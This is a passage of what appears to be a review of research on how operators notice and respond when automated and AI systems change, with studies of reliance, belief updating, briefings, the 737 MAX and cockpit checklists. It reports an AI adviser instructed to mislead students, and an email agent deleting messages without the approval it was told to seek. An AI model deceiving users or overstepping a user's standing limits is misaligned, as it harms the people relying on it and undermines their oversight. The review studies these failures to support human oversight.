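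For the photograph searchers, *z*(0.5698) is 0.18 and *z*(0.6162) is 0.30, so *d'* is −0.12. The negative value means that they reported a change slightly more often when there was none than when there was one. People who cannot tell the models apart could get this result by chance or by following a misleading cue, so the searchers probably could not tell the difference.

The same measure, applied to the fitted figures from the scratch inspection, gives a *d'* of about 1.5 after 100 trials for a 5-point loss from 90 per cent, and about 1.0 for the same loss from 75 per cent. Participants were therefore better at detecting a decline in the more reliable system, although its threshold was higher. They also did far better than the photograph searchers, who faced a seemingly much bigger change. The inspectors could judge by a long run of similar items, whereas the searchers compared one round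 with the next, usually with a different photograph, so their results would have differed even if the model had stayed the same.

For each comparison, the website displayed the number of results and the waiting time for both rounds. Neither had a significant effect on the participants' answers, although one model typically returned many times more results than the other. For some participants, the researchers added a 12-second delay to one of the models, and this made no difference either.

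Participants' answers did depend on how accurate they thought the model had been in each round. According to the paper's findings, a bigger difference in perceived accuracy made people more likely to report a change, though its methods section describes the opposite effect. Each match a participant found raised her accuracy rating by roughly 17 to 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100. But some photographs had no match in the database, so a participant could easily think the model had become worse when the photograph was just harder.

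Their ratings averaged 34 points for the new model and 18 for the old one, although they didn't know which was which. A difference of this size shows up over two thousand searches, but it is too small to help one person compare two rounds. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how they worked.

In a second study by the same team, ten regular users of the real website, Civil War Photo Sleuth, kept diaries for two weeks after the site added the new model next to the old one, with a button to switch between them. They knew that one model was new, but nobody told them how it differed. Seven of the ten generally preferred the new model. Across 100 photographs, they chose the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both for 19.

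The volunteers' theories about the difference conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features, such as the beard, chin and forehead. Two suspected that the old model gave particular weight to hats. The old model felt slower to one volunteer because it returned more results, although both models took the same time. Ten volunteers are too few to say how common such theories are, but their diaries suggest that a bare announcement helps people notice a change and leaves them to guess what it means.

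### What more alertness would achieve

Asking operators to be more alert partly means asking them to report problems more readily. The scratch inspection gives a rough idea of how many reports would be false. Suppose that a system starts at 90 per cent reliability and has fallen to 85 per cent in one of every twenty batches of 100 results. In a thousand batches there are 50 real declines. A typical inspector would report about 28 of them and raise about 82 false reports, so roughly one report in four would be right.

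An inspector who presses the button more readily, one standard deviation above the average, would catch about 45 of the 50 declines. But she would also raise about 368 false reports, so one in nine of her reports would be right. The rate of one decline in twenty is hypothetical, but if real declines are rarer, the proportion of false reports is higher. Managers who receive mostly false reports may well stop acting on them.

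An operator who counts a system's mistakes over a long period is better placed to notice a change than one who relies on an impression. Tan and colleagues recommend training operators to spot a slow decline and giving them displays that summarise the system's recent performance, though their experiment tested neither.

In the cockpit, a general request for alertness has a different weakness, in that it doesn't tell the pilot where to look. The trainee on flight 214 was working hard, but he was focused on the descent path because he thought the automation was controlling the speed. He needed to know that pulling the throttles back in that mode switches off the speed control, and to remember it at that moment.

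People who use AI products are in some ways less able to notice a change than either group. A silent update comes with no label, users have no practice phase to show them what normal looks like, and their requests vary much as the photographs did. A vendor therefore shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that an update changed nothing. Complaints are also weak evidence that something did change, since the photograph searchers reported a change about six times in ten when the model was the same.

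## Why do operators keep relying on a system after it has changed?

An operator who has not noticed a change will go on using the system as before. Operators also keep relying on a system after seeing it make several mistakes, partly because they direct their attention elsewhere and partly because they misread the first few failures.

### Attention moves to other work

Suppose a pharmacist takes a minute to reread each prescription after her software has checked it, and the software misses one dangerous drug combination in every 2,000 prescriptions. She would have to read for about 33 hours to find a single mistake, while customers wait at the counter, so it is reasonable for her to reread fewer prescriptions. If the software then becomes ten times worse, she would find a mistake about every three hours. Rereading may well be worth her time at that point, but she can discover the change only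 by rereading.

Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes them as overlapping and traces both to attention. For example, a pharmacist can have the patient's record on her screen and still give it little thought because the software has already supplied an answer.

Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, so training that seems to work in a quiet classroom may do less on a busy shift. Adding a second person may not solve the problem either, because the reviewers found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals. Their account also helps explain why they doubt that training can prevent automation bias, since an operator who knows the software makes mistakes still has to decide which prescriptions to read.

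### The first failure after a good run

Attention explains why an operator might miss a failure, but failures can also take different forms. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two of them. Participants ran a simulated process-control plant and had to diagnose its faults. Some had no help, while others had a decision aid that was right every time for several trials and then unexpectedly failed. The aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another.

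While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. When it failed, diagnosis became slower and less accurate, and the workload rose. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, while people who received wrong advice lost much more. The researchers attribute the first result to complacency and the second to automation bias.

Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. In this study, both groups met their first failure after a perfect record, so the difference between them probably comes from the type of failure. An operator whose aid has disappeared knows that she must do the work herself, whereas an operator given wrong advice sees an answer that looks just like the earlier correct ones.

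This suggests that when a system's rules change, it is safer for the system to stop visibly than to carry on under the new rules. An AI agent that pauses to ask for approval takes up its user's time, but one that has lost a standing instruction keeps working, and the user may not notice because each action may look reasonable.

*The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a lumberjack's tree. Automation helps while it works and does harm when it fails, and the better it is, the more harm its failure does. A very good system can therefore leave its operator worse prepared for a failure than a mediocre one.

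Following an aid with a perfect record is reasonable, and one failure may not be enough to show that anything has changed. People's behavior over the next several failures is more revealing.

### A chess adviser that turned bad

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this with chess puzzles in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. Their published data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), cover 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles after three practice puzzles. For each puzzle, players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move, received feedback on that move, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. After puzzle 20, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent for one group and rose from 20 to 80 per cent for the other.

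Liu (2026) reanalysed these data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* to measure how much of their earlier performance people keep when an adviser gets worse. Liu took the share of good final moves in puzzles 11 to 20 as the baseline and divided the ten puzzles after the change into two blocks of five. The table shows results for the group whose adviser got worse.

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Share of good final moves | Share divided by baseline | Shortfall |
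|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 80% | 0.696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 20% | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 20% | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

Retained function is one minus the average shortfall:

*FR = 1 − (1/K) × Σ [1 − pₖ]₊*

*K* is the number of blocks after the change, here two, and *pₖ* is performance in block *k* divided by the baseline. The plus sign means that a negative shortfall counts as zero, so beating the baseline in one block cannot cancel a loss in another. For the chess players, *FR* is 1 − (0.701 + 0.529)/2, or 0.385, which means they lost a little under two-fifths of their earlier performance.

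Retained function depends on the baseline. It rises to 0.443 if Liu uses all of the first twenty puzzles, because the players did worse in the first ten. With either baseline the loss was large, and the players recovered only some of it during the last five puzzles.

Few of them recovered fully. Liu found that only four of the 48 players in this group whose baseline was at least 0.30 (8.3 per cent) got back to 90 per cent of it in the last block. This was a demanding test, however, because a player who had made seven good moves in ten with a strong adviser would have needed to make eight in ten with an adviser that was usually wrong.

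The moves that players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not show the same loss, which rules out harder puzzles or tiredness as the cause. The loss arose when players combined their own judgement with the AI's advice.

It is less clear how much of the loss came from misplaced reliance. The baseline of 0.696 includes the benefit of a good adviser, so a player who rejected every bad suggestion after puzzle 20 would still have fallen to her unaided level. The retained function of 0.385 therefore reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm done by bad advice. The score of 0.208 just after the change is close to what a player would get by accepting every suggestion from an adviser that is right one time in five. This is consistent with heavy reliance but does not prove it, since a weak player might do as badly alone.

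The original study offers better evidence that the players relied on the AI too much. Chong and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion, and that people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. They describe a vicious cycle in which a player who accepts a bad suggestion and fails the puzzle may conclude that she is playing badly. She then trusts her own next move less and accepts the next suggestion too, which is probably also bad.

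Lowering an operator's opinion of the system may not be enough to make her rely on it less. She may also need to believe that she can do better without it.

The experiment is direct evidence about a sudden change in reliability during use. It is only indirect evidence about changes of rules.

### Why a few mistakes do not change people's minds

A fall in accuracy from 80 to 20 per cent is much easier to tell from chance than the small declines in the scratch inspection. An adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 0.2 probability of being wrong on any given puzzle, 0.04 on two particular puzzles in a row and 0.008 on three. A chess player could therefore reasonably attribute the first bad suggestion to chance, but she should suspect a change by the third in a row. After puzzle 20, eight of the next ten suggestions were likely to be wrong, so the possibility of chance errors could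 justify relying on the adviser for the first few puzzles, but hardly for all ten.

Players may also have given too much weight to the adviser's good record. Suppose a player kept a perfect count. By puzzle 20, the AI has been right 16 times out of 20, and by puzzle 30 it has been right 18 times out of 30. She now estimates its accuracy at 60 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. For a system that never changes, using the whole record works best because more results give a better estimate. After a change, the old results are misleading and she would do better to ignore them, but she can do so only if she suspects a change.

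People do not keep an exact count of an AI's right and wrong answers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each task. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. This gave 7,200 estimates.

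In 67.3 per cent of trials the estimate did not move at all, and in 76.4 per cent it moved by less than five points. The researchers compared these changes with a standard statistical benchmark:

*new belief = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)*

Here *p₀* is the person's starting belief, *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers she has seen since, and *S* is the number of earlier observations her starting belief counts as. For example, someone who starts at 80 per cent with an *S* of 10 should drop to 8/11, or about 73 per cent, after one wrong answer.

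On average, the reported changes were about half as large as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount, so the low average comes largely from the many reports that stayed the same. Excluding unchanged reports naturally raises the slope, so the higher figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they start to learn.

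People were more likely to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy when a result surprised them. By the researchers' model, if someone thinks the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that she changes her estimate are nearly three times as high after a wrong answer as after a correct one. Estimates also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task than in later ones. But people who started with a higher opinion of the AI were less likely to change their estimates, other things being equal, and they have the most to unlearn if it gets worse.

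Some participants never changed their estimate in all thirty trials, even though the results they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of about 30 points, compared with 21 for the other participants.

A person whose estimate stays the same may still have changed her belief. She may have rounded to the nearest ten, or not bothered to move the slider for a small change. The reanalysis is also only indirect evidence about what operators do after a change, because it covers ordinary successes and failures rather than a sudden fall in accuracy. Still, it suggests that giving people the results will not by itself make all of them revise their opinion.

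### Reliance without feedback

Biswas's participants learned after each trial whether the AI had been right, but users of AI products often don't get this feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Psychology students answered thirty questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. It built up a track record in the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

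In two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In a third, it was the one she had answered correctly and with the most confidence, so the AI's answer to it was always wrong. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | AI right in all four earlier conversations | AI wrong in all four |
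|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied less on a bad adviser only if they received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent in the last row was not statistically significant.

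Feedback did not protect students against a change in the AI, and may have made them more vulnerable. Two-thirds of those who knew that the AI had been right four times gave up a correct answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of, compared with 38 per cent of those who had no feedback. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been reliable argued for a wrong answer to a question that 24 students were unsure about, and persuaded 96 per cent of them. An operator who has carefully confirmed that a system works well may therefore be especially likely to follow it just after it changes.

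The experiments also suggest that operators' trust in a system does not come only from its early successes. Students relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. Their reliance stayed roughly level without feedback, but when they received feedback, it fell when the AI was wrong and rose when it was right. Many operators may already have high expectations when they start using a system.

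Students sometimes followed the adviser even when they knew it was bad. Those who had received feedback judged fairly accurately how often it had been wrong, yet the consistently wrong adviser still persuaded 61 per cent of them on questions where they were unsure. They also could not tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the AI was following instructions to mislead them. An operator with the same difficulty could not tell a system that makes more mistakes from one that is working under different rules.

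These results probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary system would be after it gets worse, because this one was trying to persuade. In the third experiment, a message that only stated the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17 per cent of the students who saw it, compared with 42 per cent for a conversation. An AI that argues for its answer is harder to resist than one that only displays it, and most AI assistants will explain their answers if asked.

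### Rejecting a system that is right

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, so teaching them to distrust a system that has got worse has a drawback if most of its advice is still right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had made their own judgement first were sceptical of an AI that contradicted them. When they rightly changed their answer, they were no more confident than people were when they made a mistake.

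Liu measured the harm with two other datasets. In one, 244 people each made 24 judgements about art, and in the other, 223 dermatologists each made 24 in their own field. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 judgements.

On the five cases where the AI was wrong, the art judges were right 51.2 per cent of the time before the advice and 34.0 per cent after it. The dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0 to 43.9 per cent. These figures compare each person's answers before and after the advice, so the loss comes from the bad advice, which the chess baseline could not show.

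Two further figures are the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI's advice was right and the share of right first answers that they abandoned when it was wrong.

| | Corrected a wrong answer after good advice | Abandoned a right answer after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art judges | 31% | 33% |
| Dermatologists | 10% | 15% |

The dermatologists, who averaged 15.5 years of experience, were much less easily misled, but they also followed very little of the good advice. Neither group yielded more readily to good advice than to bad.

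Among the art judges, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.419). The correlation was stronger, at −0.613, for how well people held on to their first answers when the AI was wrong. This pattern is expected if people differ mainly in how readily they defer to the AI, and much less in how well they tell good advice from bad.

It also means the same habit can help before a change and hurt after it. Suppose an art judge is right half the time on her own, and gives way to good and bad advice at the rates in the table. Her accuracy rises by about 9 percentage points with an adviser that is right in 19 cases out of 24, but falls by about 10 with one that is right 20 per cent of the time, like the chess adviser after puzzle 20. She breaks even with an adviser that is right about 52 per cent of the time.

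An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad in a particular case can therefore still do well if she knows roughly how reliable the system currently is. General distrust would protect her from the bad adviser, but she would also lose most of the 9 points she gains from the good one.

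## What does a briefing before the task achieve?

The simplest way for an operator to learn how reliable a system currently is would be to hear it from someone who knows. A briefing gives operators information before a task about what to expect and what to do. It can cover how often the system is right, when it is most likely to be wrong, or how it works. Researchers have studied all of these, but nearly always with a system that stayed the same after the briefing, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about rule changes.

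### How often is the system right?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people each read five transcripts from a 1950s American television game show. In the show, a panel questions three contestants who all claim to be the same person. The participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own answers or switch.

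The guesses came from OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers told half of the participants the AI's score and the others only that an AI had made guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer, score hidden | Switched, score known | Change in accuracy after switching, score hidden | Change, score known |
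|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who did not know the score switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. On average they expected the AI to be right about three times in five. This was correct for the best adviser, so knowing the score made little difference to how its users behaved. Users of the other two advisers had expected too much, and they switched less once they knew the score. A reliability figure seems to change behaviour mainly when it differs from what people already believe.

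The changes in accuracy somewhat overstate the benefit of disclosing the AI's score. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know the score fell from about 31 per cent correct to 26 per cent after switching, while those who knew it stayed at about 25 per cent. The informed group lost nothing by switching, but its own guesses, made before anyone mentioned an AI, had been worse, and the two groups finished almost level. The fall in switching is firmer evidence of the benefit, although people who knew that the AI had got only one answer in five right still switched to it 14 per cent of the time. They also had better information than most operators could hope for, because the score described the cases in front of them.

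The participants got no feedback on their guesses during the task. A briefing seems to add less when people do get feedback. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), people looked for threats in images with the help of an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. Those who knew in advance how likely the alarm was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from the results.

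Schuler's work also suggests that one overall accuracy figure is not enough. People adjusted separately to how often the system was right when it raised an alarm and when it stayed silent, and these rates can be very different. Suppose a pharmacist's software screens 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 contain a dangerous combination. It catches 18 of them and also raises 82 false alarms, so it is right about 916 prescriptions, or 92 per cent. But only 18 of its 100 warnings are real, while 898 of the 900 prescriptions it does not flag are safe. A pharmacist who hears only "92 per cent accurate" will trust the warnings too much.

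A reliability figure describes past performance, so it can mislead an operator after a system changes. It can also help her notice the change if she has a rule for using it. Suppose she is told that a system is right 90 per cent of the time and that she should report it if she finds eight or more mistakes in a sample of 40 results. If reliability has not changed, she has about a 4 per cent chance of finding that many. The chance rises to about 24 per cent if reliability has fallen to 85 per cent, and to about 82 per cent if it has fallen to 75 per cent. The rule would therefore miss most small declines, but it would usually catch a large one without relying on her impression.

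### When is it likely to be wrong?

An operator with many results to check also needs to know which ones to look at. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people how an automated system's reliability depended on the situation. The automation was consistently highly reliable, a condition known to make people miss failures. People given the information detected significantly more failures. They also divided their attention more efficiently, apparently because they understood the automation better.

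This is encouraging because it concerns attention, the main source of complacency. But Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with those of earlier experiments, who had received no information about reliability, rather than with a concurrent control group. Differences in participants or procedure could therefore explain part of the improvement.

Arithmetic shows why the effect is plausible. The pharmacist had to reread for about 33 hours to find each mistake that her software missed. Suppose she learns that four in five of these misses involve patients on eight or more drugs, who account for a tenth of the prescriptions. She would then find a mistake about every four hours by rereading only those patients' prescriptions, compared with about every 150 hours by rereading the rest.

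The briefing also leads her to pay less attention to other patients. If an update moves the software's mistakes to children's doses, she will focus on the wrong prescriptions. Information about when a system fails is probably the most useful kind while the system stays the same, but it can go out of date without any sign.

### How does it work?

Driving researchers have tested briefings about the system itself, mostly with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to stay a set distance behind the car in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

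*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which 51 drivers drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same system. One group of 17 read a correct description of the system. Another read a description that left out the problems they would meet. The last group read about those problems and others that never occurred.

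The drivers also had a visual side task to do whenever they thought it was safe. Drivers who expect trouble should do less of it, so their rate of work on it showed whether they anticipated a risky situation. Correctly informed drivers cut back before the system reached its limits, while those given the incomplete description did so only after a problem had surprised them once.

By the end, experience had moved all three groups' understanding towards that of the correctly informed group, but trust fell throughout among drivers with the incomplete description. Trust rose steadily among correctly informed drivers, although they met the same problems as the others, and it also rose, from a lower start, among those who had read too many warnings.

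Drivers warned about problems that never occurred had already become less cautious in the corresponding situations by the second drive. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues found the same thing on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. They learned most on the first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. By then they had a stable understanding of the system, but they tended to forget limits they had read about and never encountered.

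Forgetting is a serious problem for rule changes, because the rules that matter most are often the ones that seldom apply. The trainee on Asiana flight 214 may have heard the warning about HOLD mode, but a pilot can fly for months without needing it, and by then his memory of it has probably faded. The dissertation recommends periodically reminding drivers of a system's limits, for example on the car's display, but it did not test reminders.

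A later simulator study, *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), is closer to a system with several modes. Its 45 drivers used a car that combined partial automation, which required them to watch the road throughout, with conditional automation, which let them look away but required them to take over when prompted. All the drivers encountered the same limits during half-hour drives. Beforehand, some had read about all the system's limits and all the conditions for switching it on, while others had read about only a third of each.

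Drivers with complete information understood the system as well before setting off as the other group did by the end of the drive. They also relied on the automation more appropriately, but they did not take over any faster or better when the car needed them to.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' responses to a system failure depended on their mental model of the system but not on their trust in it. These drivers included regular users of cruise control, who may have built up their understanding over years. Knowledge gained that way could be easier to use in an emergency than something read half an hour earlier. People who understand a system well may also be better drivers in general, which a briefing would not change.

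### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Boeing withheld information of this kind from the pilots of the 737 MAX, a new version of its 737 airliner. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It depended on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, this sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157.

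According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of Indonesia's accident investigation committee, the KNKT, said that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, explains why. Pilots moving from the previous model took "differences training", which covers only what is new. For the MAX, this was a computer course that the FAA estimated would take about two hours, with no simulator time. Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to practise responding to an MCAS failure, or even to know that MCAS existed.

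Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep the training short. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. In July 2014, more than two years before the FAA decided what training to require, Boeing announced that the MAX would need no simulator training. A company that sells an update as a small change has an incentive to brief its customers as if the change were small.

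Boeing's safety case depended on pilots handling an unexplained fault correctly. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the company reasoned that pilots would readily notice an unintended movement because the trim wheel in the cockpit would spin, the aircraft's path would change or the controls would feel heavier. Boeing expected that they could hold the nose up with the control column. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser, meaning that the tail surface keeps moving when it should not, and follow the existing emergency procedure.

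Boeing had evidence against this. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and "found this catastrophic". The House committee says Boeing did not pass the result to the FAA.

Crews were also missing an alert, AOA Disagree, that was meant to warn them when the aircraft's two angle sensors gave different readings. On most of the fleet it did not work unless the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. Boeing employees knew this, but the pilots did not. The committee notes that Boeing, the FAA and other experts don't consider the alert critical to safety. But an operator who believes a warning works will take its absence to mean that nothing is wrong, so the pilots were worse off than if they had known they had no such alert.

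A briefing could have told crews that MCAS existed, that one faulty sensor could trigger it, and that it might act again after they had corrected it. The last point may have been the most useful, because Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, but the crew of flight 610 faced repeated movements. Without knowing about MCAS, they had to work out the cause while handling several other alerts and talking to air traffic control.

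It is less clear that this would have saved the aircraft. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the KNKT's finding that the pilots also had trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication, and that the same weaknesses had appeared earlier in training. A two-hour computer course would not have fixed these problems, even if it had described MCAS in full. Between the two crashes, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines more information, including a bulletin for the operations manual and an emergency directive, but the second aircraft still crashed.

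The driving studies suggest that a briefing can give a person a correct understanding of a system and still leave her slow to act when it fails. Boeing came round to this view in January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service.

### Confidence in an old description

A briefing can cover only what its writer understands. Boeing knew about MCAS and could have described it, but for other changes nobody knows enough to write the briefing. Even the official manual for the autopilot Rushby analyzed contained an error about one case, and AI developers often don't know what an update will change for each customer.

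A good briefing may also make people overconfident after a change. In the simulator study, trust grew most smoothly among drivers whose description matched what they experienced, which was appropriate because the description stayed true. If the researchers had changed the cruise control after the third drive, those drivers would have had the most reason to keep trusting it. The researchers did not test this, but many of the students studied by Jones and colleagues abandoned correct answers in deference to an adviser whose record had been perfect until then, which suggests that overconfidence is a real risk.

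A briefing can describe the current rules as temporary by telling operators what could change them and where a change would show. Operators then have something to look for even when nobody has predicted the particular change. This does not require much text.

### A one-page briefing for an email agent

The page below is an illustration for an imaginary product. It assumes that a user has told an AI agent on her desktop computer to sort through her inbox and to ask before deleting anything, and that nothing in the software forces the agent to ask.

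A briefing before the task tells operators which rules hold, what can change them, how to notice a change, and how to stop the system. For example, an operator might let an email agent read their email and suggest what to delete, but forbid it to delete, archive or send anything until they approve a specific list. The briefing explains that this rule exists only because the operator typed it, and that the agent's delete command works without approval. After a few hundred emails, the software will replace the session record with a short summary that may omit the rule, and a trial on a small inbox will not show this problem. The rule can also stop applying if the operator chooses "always allow" when the agent asks for permission, or if someone else changes the agent's settings. Operators should expect no warning, so they keep the Trash folder open in a separate window. Emails there that they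 did not approve show that the rule has gone. Other signs are a notice that the session has been summarised, or the agent writing "I am deleting" instead of "I suggest deleting". Operators work in batches of 100 emails, retype the rule at the start of each batch and after any summary notice, and then check the Trash folder before letting the agent continue. They should not rely on typing "stop". Instead, they close the agent's program on the computer where it is running or, if they can't reach that computer, remove the agent's access in the email account's security settings. They find both controls before they begin and stay near the computer while the agent is working. Afterwards, they restore anything they did not approve from the Trash folder and start a new session before using the agent again.

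Most of these instructions are based on failures with real and simulated inboxes. Repeating the rule is worthwhile but not sufficient, since the agent tested by Wang and colleagues sometimes deleted emails even after the rule was repeated. The briefing therefore also names the Trash folder, where the user can check for deletions without relying on the agent's reports. The advice on stopping comes from Summer Yue's experience.

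The part of the briefing page about what can change the rules will go out of date first, because it describes how one version of the software treats long sessions. Whoever writes the page should put the date and version number at the top and check the page again after every update. The user should read it at the start of each long session, because her memory of a warning about something that has never happened to her will fade within weeks.

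## What do checklists and call-outs add during the task?

A briefing helps only if the operator remembers it at the right moment. A checklist leaves her less to remember, because she reads each step when she needs to take it. Much of the research is on cockpit checklists, and the shipping and process industries have traditionally looked to aviation for guidance on their own.

### Doing from the list, or doing and then confirming

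Degani and Wiener observed 72 airline flights and interviewed pilots from seven US airlines. Their report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), describes two main ways of using a checklist.

For each item on a read-and-do checklist, one pilot reads it out, and the other carries it out and announces the result. With a do-then-confirm checklist, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to verify the most important settings. They do this by challenge and response, in which one pilot reads "Flaps?", both look at the flap setting, and the other pilot states it. Most airlines prefer do-then-confirm or a mixture of the two.

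Do-then-confirm gives the crew a second chance to catch a wrong setting. With read-and-do, a crew that loses its place after an interruption may skip an item and never return to it. Read-and-do is still better for tasks that people do too rarely to remember, such as dealing with a failure.

Long lists create their own mistakes. Two airlines flying the Boeing 757 had checklists of 50 and 13 items for the period between engine start and take-off. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that people make an error on about one item in 100 if they cannot tick items off, and on about three in 1,000 if they can. If *e* is the error rate per item and *n* the number of items, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

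*P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ*

| Length of checklist | No way to tick items off | Items ticked off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 39% | 14% |
| 13 items | 12% | 4% |

These figures are rough because cockpits differ from control rooms. A short list also forces the crew to rely on their memory and the aircraft's automatic warnings for everything it leaves out.

### What starts a checklist

Someone has to remember to start a checklist. Pilots often rely on cues, such as the doors closing or the aircraft reaching the line before the runway. In 1987, new weather information and runway data interrupted the crew of Northwest flight 255 as they taxied out at Detroit. Northwest pilots usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of moving, but by the time this crew had dealt with the interruptions, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded pilots to start it. They took off without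 extending the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, and crashed.

A checklist therefore works best for a change that its designers foresaw and that has a visible trigger. Switching an autopilot to its landing mode is one such change. A silent change doesn't prompt operators to use the checklist, as the crew of a three-engined airliner discovered during a stop in Chicago.

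Mechanics worked on one of the aircraft's levers until 15 minutes before departure. During the work, they moved the three engine start levers out of the cut-off position and did not put them back. The crew then ran the short checklist for intermediate stops, which leaves out the start levers because they should still be where the crew left them. A pilot noticed the levers only during the engine start, when the engine was turning faster than expected and its temperature rose to about the maximum allowed.

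The longer version of the checklist, which the crew had used when they took over the aircraft earlier that day, includes the start levers and would have caught this, but they had no reason to choose it. Degani and Wiener suggest that captains consider what other people have done to the aircraft and run the longer list if necessary. This is good advice when the captain knows that somebody has worked on the aircraft, but a person using an AI product often doesn't know that the vendor has updated it.

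Some changes are too unusual for a checklist to cover. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a captain whose first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Neither pilot noticed until the altitude alert sounded, when the plane was 250 feet too high.

An airline trade association proposed that pilots scan the mode display deliberately, and not only to confirm a mode they have just selected, because many mode changes happen without any action by the pilot. In effect, the scan becomes a checklist item that the crew repeats whether or not anything seems to have happened.

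### What crews do with their checklists

Degani and Wiener saw pilots recite the checklist from memory in the dark, or touch the card without picking it up. Others gave the correct response as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking at the setting.

Two decades later, *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reported on 60 flights by three airlines, in a study funded by NASA and the FAA. Observers recorded every deviation from procedure and whether the crew caught it.

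| Type of deviation | Number | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

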